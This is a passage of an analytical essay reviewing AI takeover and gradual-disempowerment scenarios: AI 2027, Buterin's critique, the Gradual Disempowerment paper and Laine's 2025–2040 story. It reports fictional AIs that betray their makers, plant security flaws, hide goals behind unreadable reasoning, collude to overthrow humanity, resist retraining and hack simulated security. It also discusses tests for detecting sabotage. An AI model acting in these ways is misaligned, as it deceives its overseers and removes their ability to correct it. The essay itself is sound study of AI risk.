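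OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. To restore it, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. America still builds special economic zones and robot weapons in a race with China. DeepCent's AI is still misaligned, and it secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space. OpenBrain's aligned system accepts. Around 2030, a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government, and countries begin to join a world government under obvious American control.

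To ordinary people, 2028 looks much the same in both endings. AI 2027 uses almost identical sentences in each to describe job losses, soaring growth and grateful workers. To tell which future they were in, people would need to know whether humans could still read and test what the leading system was thinking, because prosperity and good public policy appear in both.

The Oversight Committee, made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, now holds power. It keeps the 2028 election mostly fair by giving both major parties the same access to AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that a committee with this much power can coexist with democracy indefinitely. Its members might disagree and let Congress take over, or they might use the AI to entrench themselves, perhaps permanently. In Bales's terms, the slowdown prevents incapacitation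 but leaves open whether most people will be disenfranchised.

AI 2027 doesn't recommend this path either. It says the path relies on optimistic technical assumptions and on virtuous people winning power struggles. Its authors later set out their own policy proposal, Plan A.

### Buterin's reply

The case for air filters and rapid disease testing is part of Vitalik Buterin's wider objection that the leading AI in the race ending acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Kokotajlo sees no contradiction, because he imagines that OpenBrain and DeepCent absorb or crush their competitors in 2028. Their AIs therefore develop nearly all the new technology, including anything that people might use for defence.

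Buterin makes a similar case about hacking. An AI that finds software flaws gives attackers an advantage only while they alone have it. Once developers have one too, they can fix the flaws before releasing a program. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario claims. This is a good argument about what is technically possible, but in the story OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, so the system best able to find the flaws has reasons to leave some in place. Kokotajlo also points out that secure networks would not be enough to win a war. France might protect its power grid and still face an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies.

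Most of these defences would matter in 2030, which AI 2027 places long after humans have lost control. If they worked, they might deter Consensus-1 from attacking, and people would survive. That would be far better than extinction, but Consensus-1 would still run the armies, factories and governments, and people would not regain their influence.

Buterin wants people to have their own AI, loyal to them, to check what a more powerful system tells them and protect them from the kind of persuasion that happens in December 2027. At first only politicians, civil servants and some company staff would need it. Kokotajlo replies that nobody in the race ending knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's system might be capable enough to do the checking, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

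In the same discussion, Tom Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could test their AI by asking it for the fifty most promising defensive technologies and asking human experts for a separate list. If the AI left out an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff could distinguish a hostile AI from one with somewhat different priorities, or agree on what to do. Lukas Finnveden replied that pressure from the whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted that this would differ from the situation he had assumed, in which OpenBrain's leaders trusted Agent-5 and only a few junior employees were suspicious. So the test might work, but only if the leaders were suspicious enough to run it.

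They also disagreed about whether rival AIs would side with each other. Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't expose the others in return for a reward from humans, who could use laws and courts to make their promises believable. Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a large enough offer, even if doing so would save them. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought people couldn't enforce such a deal.

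Buterin concludes that trying to build one dominant, well-behaved AI is dangerous, because nobody could resist it if its alignment failed. He wants AI to be spread widely enough that no one gets far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees that the world should not rely on a single dominant AI, but he insists that the most powerful systems must be aligned, since defences won't always be feasible. He also challenges Buterin to write his own version of the story up to 2035. He predicts that Buterin will struggle to explain who builds the loyal AI advisers, because nobody could build them before 2028 and Agent-5 might by then be working against them.

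### How the dates have held up

As of October 2026, only the opening chapters of *AI 2027* cover dates that have passed. In the scenario, the rest of the plot is set off in March 2027 by an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply.

AI 2027 draws largely on existing trends for its chapters on 2025 and 2026, and presents them as more reliable than what follows. It predicted that annual spending on data centres would double to $400 billion in 2025 and that the leading company would earn $35 billion in 2026. Forecasts like these are easy to check, but even perfect accuracy would be weak evidence about whether an AI will deceive an oversight committee. Kokotajlo's earlier record has the same limitation. His 2021 scenario correctly predicted chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million, but it also predicted many things that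 did not happen.

When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI. Their median dates, by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later because they also gave weight to much slower progress. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. A July 2025 update made the forecast's median a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. Kokotajlo wrote that month that a colleague had told him to call the scenario "AI 2028" and that he should have listened.

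The timing depends heavily on whether progress keeps accelerating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long the same work takes a person. It found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Buterin extends the seven-month trend and gets an AI that can work alone for the equivalent of a whole human career by the mid-2030s. A four-month trend would get there by about 2031. AI 2027 assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking, which is how it gets a superhuman coder by March 2027.

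The plot could still work if it started later, but a slower pace would change it more. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything within 2027, but AI 2027 says this could plausibly take up to five times longer. About two months pass between the leaked memo and the last month of human control. If events moved at a fifth of that speed, the Oversight Committee would have most of a year to bring in outside researchers and question Agent-4 properly, as it does in the slowdown ending.

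## The "Gradual Disempowerment" paper: how human influence could drain away without a coup

In *AI 2027*, people lose control because an AI has its own goals and hides them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control without such deception, because companies, governments and individuals would have good reasons to hand over a little more work and judgement to AI each year. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published the paper in January 2025. A later version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared in July at ICML, a major machine learning conference. It is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments, so readers have to judge it by its reasoning and historical parallels.

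### Six claims

The argument has six steps.

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which shape humanity's future. These systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly reward and produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep the systems aligned explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
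3. If the systems relied less on human labour and thought, people would have less of both kinds of influence, and the results might drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest. A company can use its wealth to influence regulation, for example, and then use favourable regulation to get richer.
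6. If the systems became more and more misaligned together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events. In the end they might not be able to feed or protect themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Societal alignment is the degree to which an economy, culture or state produces what people want. It differs from the alignment of a single AI system, because an AI could do exactly what a company asks while the economy stops serving people.

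Most of the argument depends on the idea that societies serve people partly because they need them. In a follow-up essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit wrote that most of civilisation's alignment with humans exists because humans are "extremely useful" to economies, states and culture. A mine owner who cares only about profit still has to pay enough for miners to turn up. A general who cares only about conquest still needs healthy recruits and farmers to feed them. Both protect ordinary people to some extent without setting out to. Nobody designed this safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

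The protection people get from voting and shopping depends partly on their being useful. Most people buy things with their wages, and a government that ignored an election would have to worry about strikes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with nearly all of the paper but thinks physical rebellion gets too little attention in its six claims. Even dictators have to keep their people alive, working and reasonably quiet, but they would no longer have to if machines did the work and the policing.

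### The economy

People influence the American economy mainly by earning and spending. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. These shares add up to more than 100% because the first divides GDP by who receives the income and the second by how the output is used. Firms therefore have to compete for workers and make things that ordinary people want.

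Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, including any new jobs that appear. They describe four reasons firms would adopt it even if nobody wanted the overall result.

The first is competitive pressure. AI may come to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supplies and prices, as well as doing routine tasks. A firm that requires a manager to approve every decision would then lose business to one that does not. The second is scalability. A company can run another copy of a trained AI as soon as it has the chips, whereas a new engineer takes many years to train. The third is governance gaps, because firms can adopt AI faster than legislators and regulators can write rules for it.

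The fourth reason, anticipatory disinvestment, can take effect before AI is able to do the work. Suppose a hospital expects AI to read medical scans within eight years. It has less reason to train radiologists now, and students have less reason to choose the field. Eight years later there are fewer radiologists to compete with the AI or check its work, so the hospital needs the AI more than it otherwise would. Such expectations could reduce human skills even if they turn out to be too optimistic.

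As wages fell, people would also lose influence as customers. Firms would gradually find it more profitable to supply other firms, governments and AI systems than to supply households.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

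People could get richer while losing influence, and household incomes alone would not reveal the loss. Suppose people at first direct all the spending in an economy, and their income then grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 30%. After ten years they are 34% richer but direct only about 10% of the spending. After twenty years they are 81% richer and direct about 1%.

People might stay in that position for a long time. They would be in more danger if the things they need became expensive. Data centres and automated factories use land and energy, which people need for food and homes. If the cost of necessities rose by 5% a year while incomes rose by 3%, an income would buy 44% less food and shelter after thirty years, and this could happen while the economy was booming. Jedlička draws attention to the paper's comparison of people in the extreme case to "cattle in an industrial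 farm", which are fed and housed for as long as it suits the business and have no say in it.

### Ownership and control

In this example, somebody or something has to direct the other 99% of spending. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that *Gradual Disempowerment* never explains why people wouldn't direct it. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone with enough chips can make more copies. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

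Davidson doesn't find this reassuring for most people, since only a small fraction own much capital. He expects wealth and power to become highly concentrated, and thinks the paper is much more convincing about how most people could lose influence than about how everyone could. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose control, because there are only a few dozen of them and they would have strong reasons to cooperate.

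The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related objection soon after the paper came out, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He pointed out that people were already cheaply copying DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and asked why the future would not be decentralised, with "plenty of human ownership". He also saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans, since those in China and America seemed unlikely to collude even with each other.

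Mowshowitz replies that the paper's argument doesn't need collusion, because competition would be enough. If one owner lets an AI run her business and another insists on understanding each decision, the first will usually win. Both still own their businesses, but the successful owner no longer makes the decisions. He suggests that the paper should have included a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act on their own, whoever owns them, because that is more efficient. This answers Cowen's point about collusion, but it is a weaker answer to Davidson, because an owner can leave every decision to a fund manager and still collect the profits and fire the manager.

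Kulveit and Duvenaud take examples from British history of owners' rights becoming empty. Kulveit's example is the tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. The medieval officials who collected customs for the king brought in money he could spend, whereas today's king has almost no say in how the government raises or uses it. Duvenaud asks in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings with absolute power ended up as figureheads. He also points to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had all the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

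The aristocracy is a better parallel than the monarchy. English kings lost much of their power violently. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 when an invading army landed. The landowners kept their estates and often stayed rich while others overtook them, which is close to relative disempowerment. But the people who overtook them were also human, so these cases support Davidson's view that most people could lose influence to a minority more than the view that everyone could lose it to AI. One of Kulveit's co-authors has replied that leaders might see the loss coming and accept it if the bargain made them rich and powerful for the next hundred years. Some probably would, but it seems a stretch to assume that nearly all would.

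For everyone else, shares would be less secure than a job. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on dividends has nothing to fall back on if she loses her shares. Living on capital income would therefore make people more dependent on the state, because its courts and police protect what they own.

### Culture

The argument about culture starts from the idea that beliefs, customs and stories evolve as people copy some and drop others. Until now, an idea that stopped its followers from working or raising children tended to die out with them. Once AI can do the work and produce the books, videos and arguments, a movement could thrive even if its ideas were bad for its human followers. Davidson, who disputes much of the paper, thinks this is a great point.

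AI can produce far more material than human writers and artists, and can adjust it for each reader. It can also be a friend, tutor or romantic partner that people talk to every day and trust more than any newspaper. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. The robots comforted them when their mothers were away. Companies will probably design the personalities of such companions to make money, which could give them great influence over what a child grows up to value. Jedlička adds that some people may instead resist an AI that seems to limit their freedom.

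Davidson replies that people would still be the audience, and that producers would have to please them if they have most of the money. He accepts that apps such as TikTok already exploit psychological weaknesses, but expects people who fall for this to do visibly badly and others to copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit answers that economists usually take people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them, so a producer who shapes what people want does not have to satisfy the preferences they started with.

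Copying successful people protects against harmful habits and beliefs best when the harm is personal and easy to see, as when gambling ruins a friend's life. It would work badly against the belief that sensible people leave important decisions to AI. Someone who held that belief might have better health, a better-run business and more free time than her neighbours, so others would have good reason to copy her. Humanity as a whole would lose influence as a result, without any individual looking worse off.

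### States

States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the government day to day. A government funded by taxes on wages loses revenue in a recession or general strike, so it has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to make sure its citizens were represented.

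The historical parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by external income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens. Several Gulf monarchies charge no personal income tax and give their citizens generous subsidies and public-sector jobs. Those citizens live comfortably but can't vote their rulers out, which resembles relative disempowerment. In Equatorial Guinea, oil produced a high average income, but much of the population stayed poor. How citizens of a rentier state fare depends largely on what its rulers choose to do with the money.

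Norway had a parliament, independent courts and competing parties long before it found oil in 1969, and they survived. That is encouraging, because today's democracies would also have established institutions when AI revenue arrived. But Norway kept taxing wages, and it still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army. AI might replace these people as well as tax revenue, so a state that lived on AI profits could need its citizens far less than any oil state does.

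Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter this much. He recalls Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. He thinks governments pay attention to citizens mainly because of what citizens could do if ignored, such as striking or rebelling. If he is right, changes in tax revenue would be less dangerous than changes in who works and who carries the guns.

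Human soldiers and police can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed after army commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Automated forces would refuse only if someone had designed them to. "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that AI will strengthen a state's security forces enough to hold off a revolution, which would remove a check that has worked even in countries without elections.

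Human influence over the law could decline more quietly. Politicians might still vote on each bill but rely on AI to recommend what to pass, draft the text and explain existing law. Officials might start to see human decisions as "an inefficiency or security risk". Davidson doesn't object to this if the AI serves people well. He compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. Whether aligned AI would prevent the whole process is a separate dispute, but his comparison leaves out how citizens would correct the AI's mistakes. Legislators who could no longer understand the law without AI would struggle to tell whether the AI needed replacing.

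### How one system's problems spread to the others

The most familiar remedy for lost wages is redistribution, in which the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could protect people's living standards, but point out that it moves the burden from the economy to the state. People who once had wages as well as votes would depend on the state for their income just as it was losing its reasons to listen to them. Companies that profit from AI would also have more money than ever to spend on lobbying for lower payments.

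In his follow-up essay, Kulveit compares many replies he has heard to a shell game, because each relies on another system staying healthy. When he says people may lose economic power, someone answers that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state may lose interest in people, the answer is that democratic values will restrain it. When he says culture may change too, someone suggests an economic or political fix. Each answer is reasonable, but if all three systems are weakening because they need people less, the fixes may fail together.

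This is a good reason to distrust any plan that deals with one system and takes the others for granted, but it does not show that the decline must continue. Suppose each unit of influence that people lose in the economy makes them lose *a* units in politics, and each unit they lose in politics makes them lose another *b* units in the economy. An initial economic loss of one unit then grows to 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which levels off at 1/(1 − ab) if ab is less than 1. The total is about 1.3 units if *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and about 5.3 if both are 0.9. If ab is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until people have no influence left.

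Kulveit and colleagues give plausible reasons for thinking that *a* and *b* are greater than zero, but they do not estimate their size, and the catastrophe depends on it. The links also work in the other direction. A state that still answers to voters can protect their incomes, and voters with secure incomes can defend the state's independence. By the paper's own account, the systems start out fairly well aligned, so these helpful links would be working from the beginning.

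### Whether institutions serve people now

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges that starting point. It cites a study of 1,779 US policy questions between 1981 and 2002 by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. The essay also suggests that people are already becoming less able to notice and correct a decline. The share of American adults at or below the lowest level of literacy in an international survey rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

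Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in a footnote. They claim only that AI threatens whatever alignment there is, not that today's systems are just or fully satisfy people's preferences. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that modern societies often serve people terribly, but produce so much that even a terrible job has been good enough.

Gilens and Page found that ordinary Americans often get the policies they want because wealthy Americans want them too. This fits the paper's argument, which would attribute some of that agreement to the need for workers. An employer who opposes higher taxes may still support schools, roads and public health because her business depends on them. If she no longer needed employees, she might lose interest in paying for the schools.

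The objection is a bigger problem for hopes of reversing the decline. If voters already struggle to win against wealthy interests, they have less chance of winning once those interests control most of the economy. In the arithmetic above, the helpful links would be weaker than the first of the six claims implies. That makes the paper's conclusion more worrying, though it also means that some of the decline would come from political problems that predate AI.

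### Resistance and backlash

Jedlička finds that these accounts leave out certain reactions, which he calls negative feedback. Those reactions would change the arithmetic above. If people organise and win back *r* units of influence for every unit they lose, the total loss becomes 1/(1 − ab + r). When ab is 1, the loss would otherwise grow without limit, but an *r* of 0.5 would hold it to two units.

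Jedlička has historical reasons to expect a reaction. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison the data that companies use for training. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites. Jedlička imagines two political camps forming: "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

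He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, and China's Communist Party can control how firms use AI. He thinks the paper's prediction of a "global and permanent" loss ignores these differences. These differences would certainly slow the process in some places. But a country that protected human jobs would still have to compete with those that did not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace whoever holds back. The pressure to compete would depend on how much a country relied on trade and feared its neighbours' armies.

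Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a case where people expect a technological breakthrough and react strongly enough to redirect or stop the technology. Fear of AI might have this effect before AI itself changes history, so predictions of disempowerment could help to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, so Jedlička overstates his case when he describes people in their account as passive onlookers. They discuss AI companies' growing influence over policy and public opinion, and suggest that states could use AI to shape people's beliefs and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise. But they explain why resistance might fail and say much less about what would happen if it partly succeeded. Jedlička is right that partial success could lead to very different futures.

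His own examples show how much depends on timing. The Luddites and the Swing rioters did not stop the machines, and he accepts that their direct effects were often short-lived. The screenwriters did better because the studios still needed them. A strike puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs the workers, and the paper's central claim is that this need will shrink. In the formula, *r* would be largest at the beginning and fall as AI took over more work. An early backlash could change the outcome, but one that began after most people had lost their jobs would have little economic leverage.

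Davidson thinks a sudden takeover might be over before anyone could respond, but a gradual process would give people enough time to see what was going wrong and use better AI to fix it. He concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. Kulveit replies in his essay that companies and governments will already rely less on humans by the time they build very capable AI, and that this AI will serve them first instead of being a neutral source of help.

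Gradual disempowerment may also happen faster than its name suggests. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks the process could take five to ten years. He also quotes the AI researcher known as davidad, who expected in early 2025 that humanity might irrecoverably lose control within one to five years, but that extinction was ten to twenty years away because robots are hard to build. On those estimates, humanity would lose control for good years before most people were in physical danger, and probably while many were still getting richer. "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes ways to measure and strengthen human influence, but says that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the decline.

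Jedlička allows that the future may follow their account for a long time before a revolt breaks out without warning. He doesn't assume that the rebels would win, and notes that a government that suppressed them could emerge stronger and delay change for decades.

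## Rudolf Laine's history to 2040 and "The Intelligence Curse"

The "Gradual Disempowerment" paper explains why people might lose influence to AI, but not when or in what order events would happen. Rudolf Laine guesses at both in *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, a three-part story from early 2025. He uses real companies and politicians, and his AI systems mostly do what people tell them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) call the story their "roughly-median scenario", which suggests they thought events were about as likely to move faster as slower. They could not rule out something like *AI 2027*, but expected AI to improve more steadily and a shortage of capable robots to delay its effects on the physical world.

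### Software first, robots later

In Laine's story, AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. By 2026 the world produces more code in a week than it did in all of 2020. OpenAI releases a model called o6 late that year, and many people in Silicon Valley declare that human-level AI has arrived. But o6 is unreliable at long tasks, and disappointment with it contributes to a market fall. Its successor in 2027 can do a lot of office work unaided for $500 a month. By the end of that year, one dollar buys as much programming as an outstanding engineer could do in a day in 2020.

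AI also speeds up AI research, though far less than in *AI 2027*. Laine's fictional Anthropic estimates that its models raise productivity by 25% in 2025 and by 60% in mid-2026. By 2028 its models far surpass people at short research tasks, but they lack that advantage in judging which experiments are worth running. The experiments also need a lot of computing power. Robots take even longer, and OpenAI sells several hundred thousand household robots in 2029 but delivers only about 15,000. By late 2031 it is shipping a million a year, and the world's robot capacity is growing about fourfold annually.

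A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the stage Laine reaches in 2027–2028. If so, Laine's world of 2028 would turn into something like *AI 2027* within months, and firms and governments would not have a decade to hand over their work to AI. Another reader complained that progress seemed to slow around 2030. Laine replied that AI keeps getting smarter in his story, but people stop noticing because a lack of intelligence no longer holds anything up.

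### Who loses work

Young people and foreign contractors lose work first. By 2026 companies have almost stopped hiring software engineers, and they take on fewer beginners in other office jobs. They rarely fire anyone, because managers like having large departments and firms that do cut staff sometimes discover too late that someone they dismissed knew something essential. Call centres abroad don't have this protection, and companies start replacing them with AI in 2025 and 2026. India and the Philippines can no longer grow by exporting services.

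By about 2030, many office workers in rich countries spend a few hours a day in meetings and approving decisions that AI has made, and spend the rest of the time chatting or looking at their phones. When they retire, nobody replaces them, so school leavers can't get the kind of job older people keep while doing very little.

Having money, on the other hand, becomes more useful. A rich person in Laine's story can spend $100,000 a year on many AI-run businesses that have no founder or employees. Most fail, but a few find tiny markets, such as helping a dozen Brazilian schools buy lunches more cheaply. The businesses as a group earn somewhat more than the stock market would.

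### AI that obeys

Early experiments in which models resist retraining look alarming, but by early 2026 researchers have promising ways to make models accept correction. By 2027 Anthropic can also change what a model is trying to achieve. In one experiment, a model is so determined to write a sad novel that it hacks through simulated security to stop a program from adding cheerful changes. Researchers then alter its internal workings so that it is just as determined to write a happy novel. Anthropic runs its best model under strict controls at first, then relaxes them as the model keeps behaving well and commercial pressure grows.

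Meanwhile, the models' written reasoning turns into a shorthand that people can't fully follow. In the takeover stories, U3 and Agent-4 hide their goals in similar conditions. A commenter pointed out that a model might recognise a test of whether it accepts correction, so passing would prove little. Laine's story gives no strong reason to think the methods would work on a model that was trying to deceive its developers, so it is poor evidence that alignment will be easy. It is still a useful test of the gradual argument, because whatever goes wrong for people in the story happens without scheming by the AIs.

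A few AI systems start earning enough to pay for their own servers. They stay small because whenever one grows, businesses that combine people and AI take its customers.

### Governments, and life in 2040

By 2027 some politicians privately realise that a falling population would no longer harm a country whose economy ran on AI. In 2028 the European Union requires human involvement in many corporate and government tasks. American Democrats propose a similar rule, which some supporters see as a basic income disguised as jobs. Governments use AI to check that firms obey such rules. But firms that keep human staff must compete with firms that have none, some of which move to countries with looser rules. The American economy grows by 5% a year in 2031–2032, yet a full basic income still looks too expensive.

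China's government has less need to bargain. By 2028 its censorship system checks almost every digital message in the country. The government also starts automating most of the military, so that the Communist Party would stay in control even if its human soldiers became unreliable.

Laine includes some of the backlash that Jedlička expects. One movement wants to return to the technology of 2020, and sacked employees start AI-powered revenge cults, a few of which carry out assassinations. But the resistance is scattered. By 2029, most people with phones spend more than six hours a day online, and recommendation algorithms have become better at keeping them content than at keeping them angry.

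In the early 2030s people still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments, but they delegate more each year. By 2040, robotic industry on Mars is growing fast enough to cover the planet by 2055. After a struggle within the Communist Party, China's leaders have promised that at least a billion Han Chinese people will always exist and be free to have children. People elsewhere can still tell AI systems what to do, and the systems obey. But the combined result is not what those people wanted, because whatever gains power and spreads fastest wins out. Laine writes that people might have more influence over this process if they understood their world and it still depended on them. In Bales's terms, they are disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

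One reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AI systems were fully helpful. The story suggests that even with excellent help, a company's owner can't stop the competition that is making human work unnecessary. Her AI might correctly advise her that she has to replace her staff to survive, and a rival's AI might give the same advice.

Another reader doubted that competition would be so harsh, arguing that spreading slightly faster than a rival usually brings only a slight advantage and that many values are compatible with spreading fast. Laine called this a good point but thought that more intelligent competitors would leave less room to depart from whatever works best. He saw plausible arguments both for endless fierce competition and for a future that nobody could ever change. The reader replied that preserving human values would use so little of a huge AI economy's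 resources that even fierce competition would not gradually eliminate them.

He also said that people in his story are protected because American leaders think of themselves as freedom-loving and Chinese leaders want their civilisation to continue. He compared this to Britain in the 1700s, where, according to the historian Christopher Brown, people opposed slavery partly because it conflicted with their idea of themselves as a uniquely liberal nation. So Laine accepts that ideals can protect people who have no economic leverage. But national pride helped only slowly, and enslaved people were still able to rebel. Parliament did not vote to end slavery in most of the empire until 1833, decades after the campaign began, and a large slave revolt in Jamaica had added to the pressure.

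### Replacing a company from the bottom up

*The Intelligence Curse* sets out the theory behind the story. It begins with the pyramid structure of large office-based firms, which hire graduates every year, give them the simplest tasks and train some of them to become managers. Drago and Laine ask readers to imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%.

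The firm first hires fewer graduates, then none. A recession or a bad quarter gives it a reason to lay off the remaining junior staff. Better systems replace middle managers and then senior ones, until only the top executives are left to direct the AI. In a few firms, the board replaces them too. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement" and say the last step is their most speculative. Each step makes the next one easier, because a firm without junior staff isn't training anyone to become a manager.

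"The Intelligence Curse" accepts that unions, regulation and jobs based on prestige or personal relationships could slow job losses. In Laine's story, managers also slow them by protecting their own departments. Mass layoffs are still surprisingly rare in the story's early 2030s, whereas the essay expects competition to force them on many industries. The same workers lose their jobs first in both works, but the later losses seem to come more slowly in Laine's story.

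People who lose office jobs could look for manual work, but wages there might fall as more people competed for it, and robots would eventually arrive. Drago and Laine cite economic modelling by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which automation makes wages plummet. In another version of the model, automation stalls after a sharp initial rise, and wages fall but later recover. Drago and Laine also quote Matthew Barnett, who takes this danger seriously even though he criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's story of sudden takeover. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence level is about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125.

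### Why the powerful might stop investing in people

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think the powerful look after ordinary people largely because people bring in taxes and profits and can vote or revolt. If AI did nearly all the work, parents might still want human teachers, but a government would no longer get richer by paying for schools. A government that taxed AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind a rival that spent the money on more AI.

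The same change would make existing wealth harder to challenge. Today an investor with billions still has to find talented people and persuade them to work for her, and some refuse. Once an AI is as good as a star researcher, she could buy copies of it instead. Ambitious people without money would lose their main way of gaining influence. In Drago and Laine's example, someone in the future might owe their power to an uncle who worked at OpenAI.

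### What oil states show

The essay is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine compare AI to oil because it needs enormous investment, a few organisations are likely to control it, and a rentier state can live on the proceeds without relying on its citizens' work.

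One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, but where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence, because minerals still in the ground don't pay for a government, and the World Bank passage they quote points to war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

"The Intelligence Curse" takes a more informative comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109.

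Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an AI-rich autocrat. A ruler could withdraw the benefits once the threat had passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones might prevent the threat from arising at all.

Norway escaped the curse because, as the economist Steinar Holden notes, it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Looking more broadly, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Botswana is encouraging because it was poor and newly independent when it discovered diamonds in 1967, yet it has held regular elections ever since, and voters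 removed the ruling party in 2024.

Taken at face value, this evidence suggests that AI wealth would make many autocracies worse and leave established democracies largely intact. The essay describes a much broader danger, in which powerful actors around the world lose their reasons to care about people. Drago and Laine agree that good institutions can break the resource curse, and they think democracy is probably necessary to break the intelligence curse too. But they don't think it would be enough, because AI would replace people throughout the economy, the army and the civil service, and unlike oil it would not run out. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so its government has never been as independent of its citizens' work as AI would make it. Drago and Laine therefore want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible,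 as well as strengthen democracy.

This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the analogy. Established democracies should cope if AI affects governments much as oil does, but if AI's effects are far stronger, we can't learn from oil states whether those democracies would survive.

Drago and Laine also use older history to argue that technology shapes who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies of ordinary men, and power then spread and inequality fell. This history supports the idea that rulers share power with the people they need to fight for them. It doesn't show how quickly a modern constitution would fail once rulers no longer needed anyone.

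### A few owners or no one

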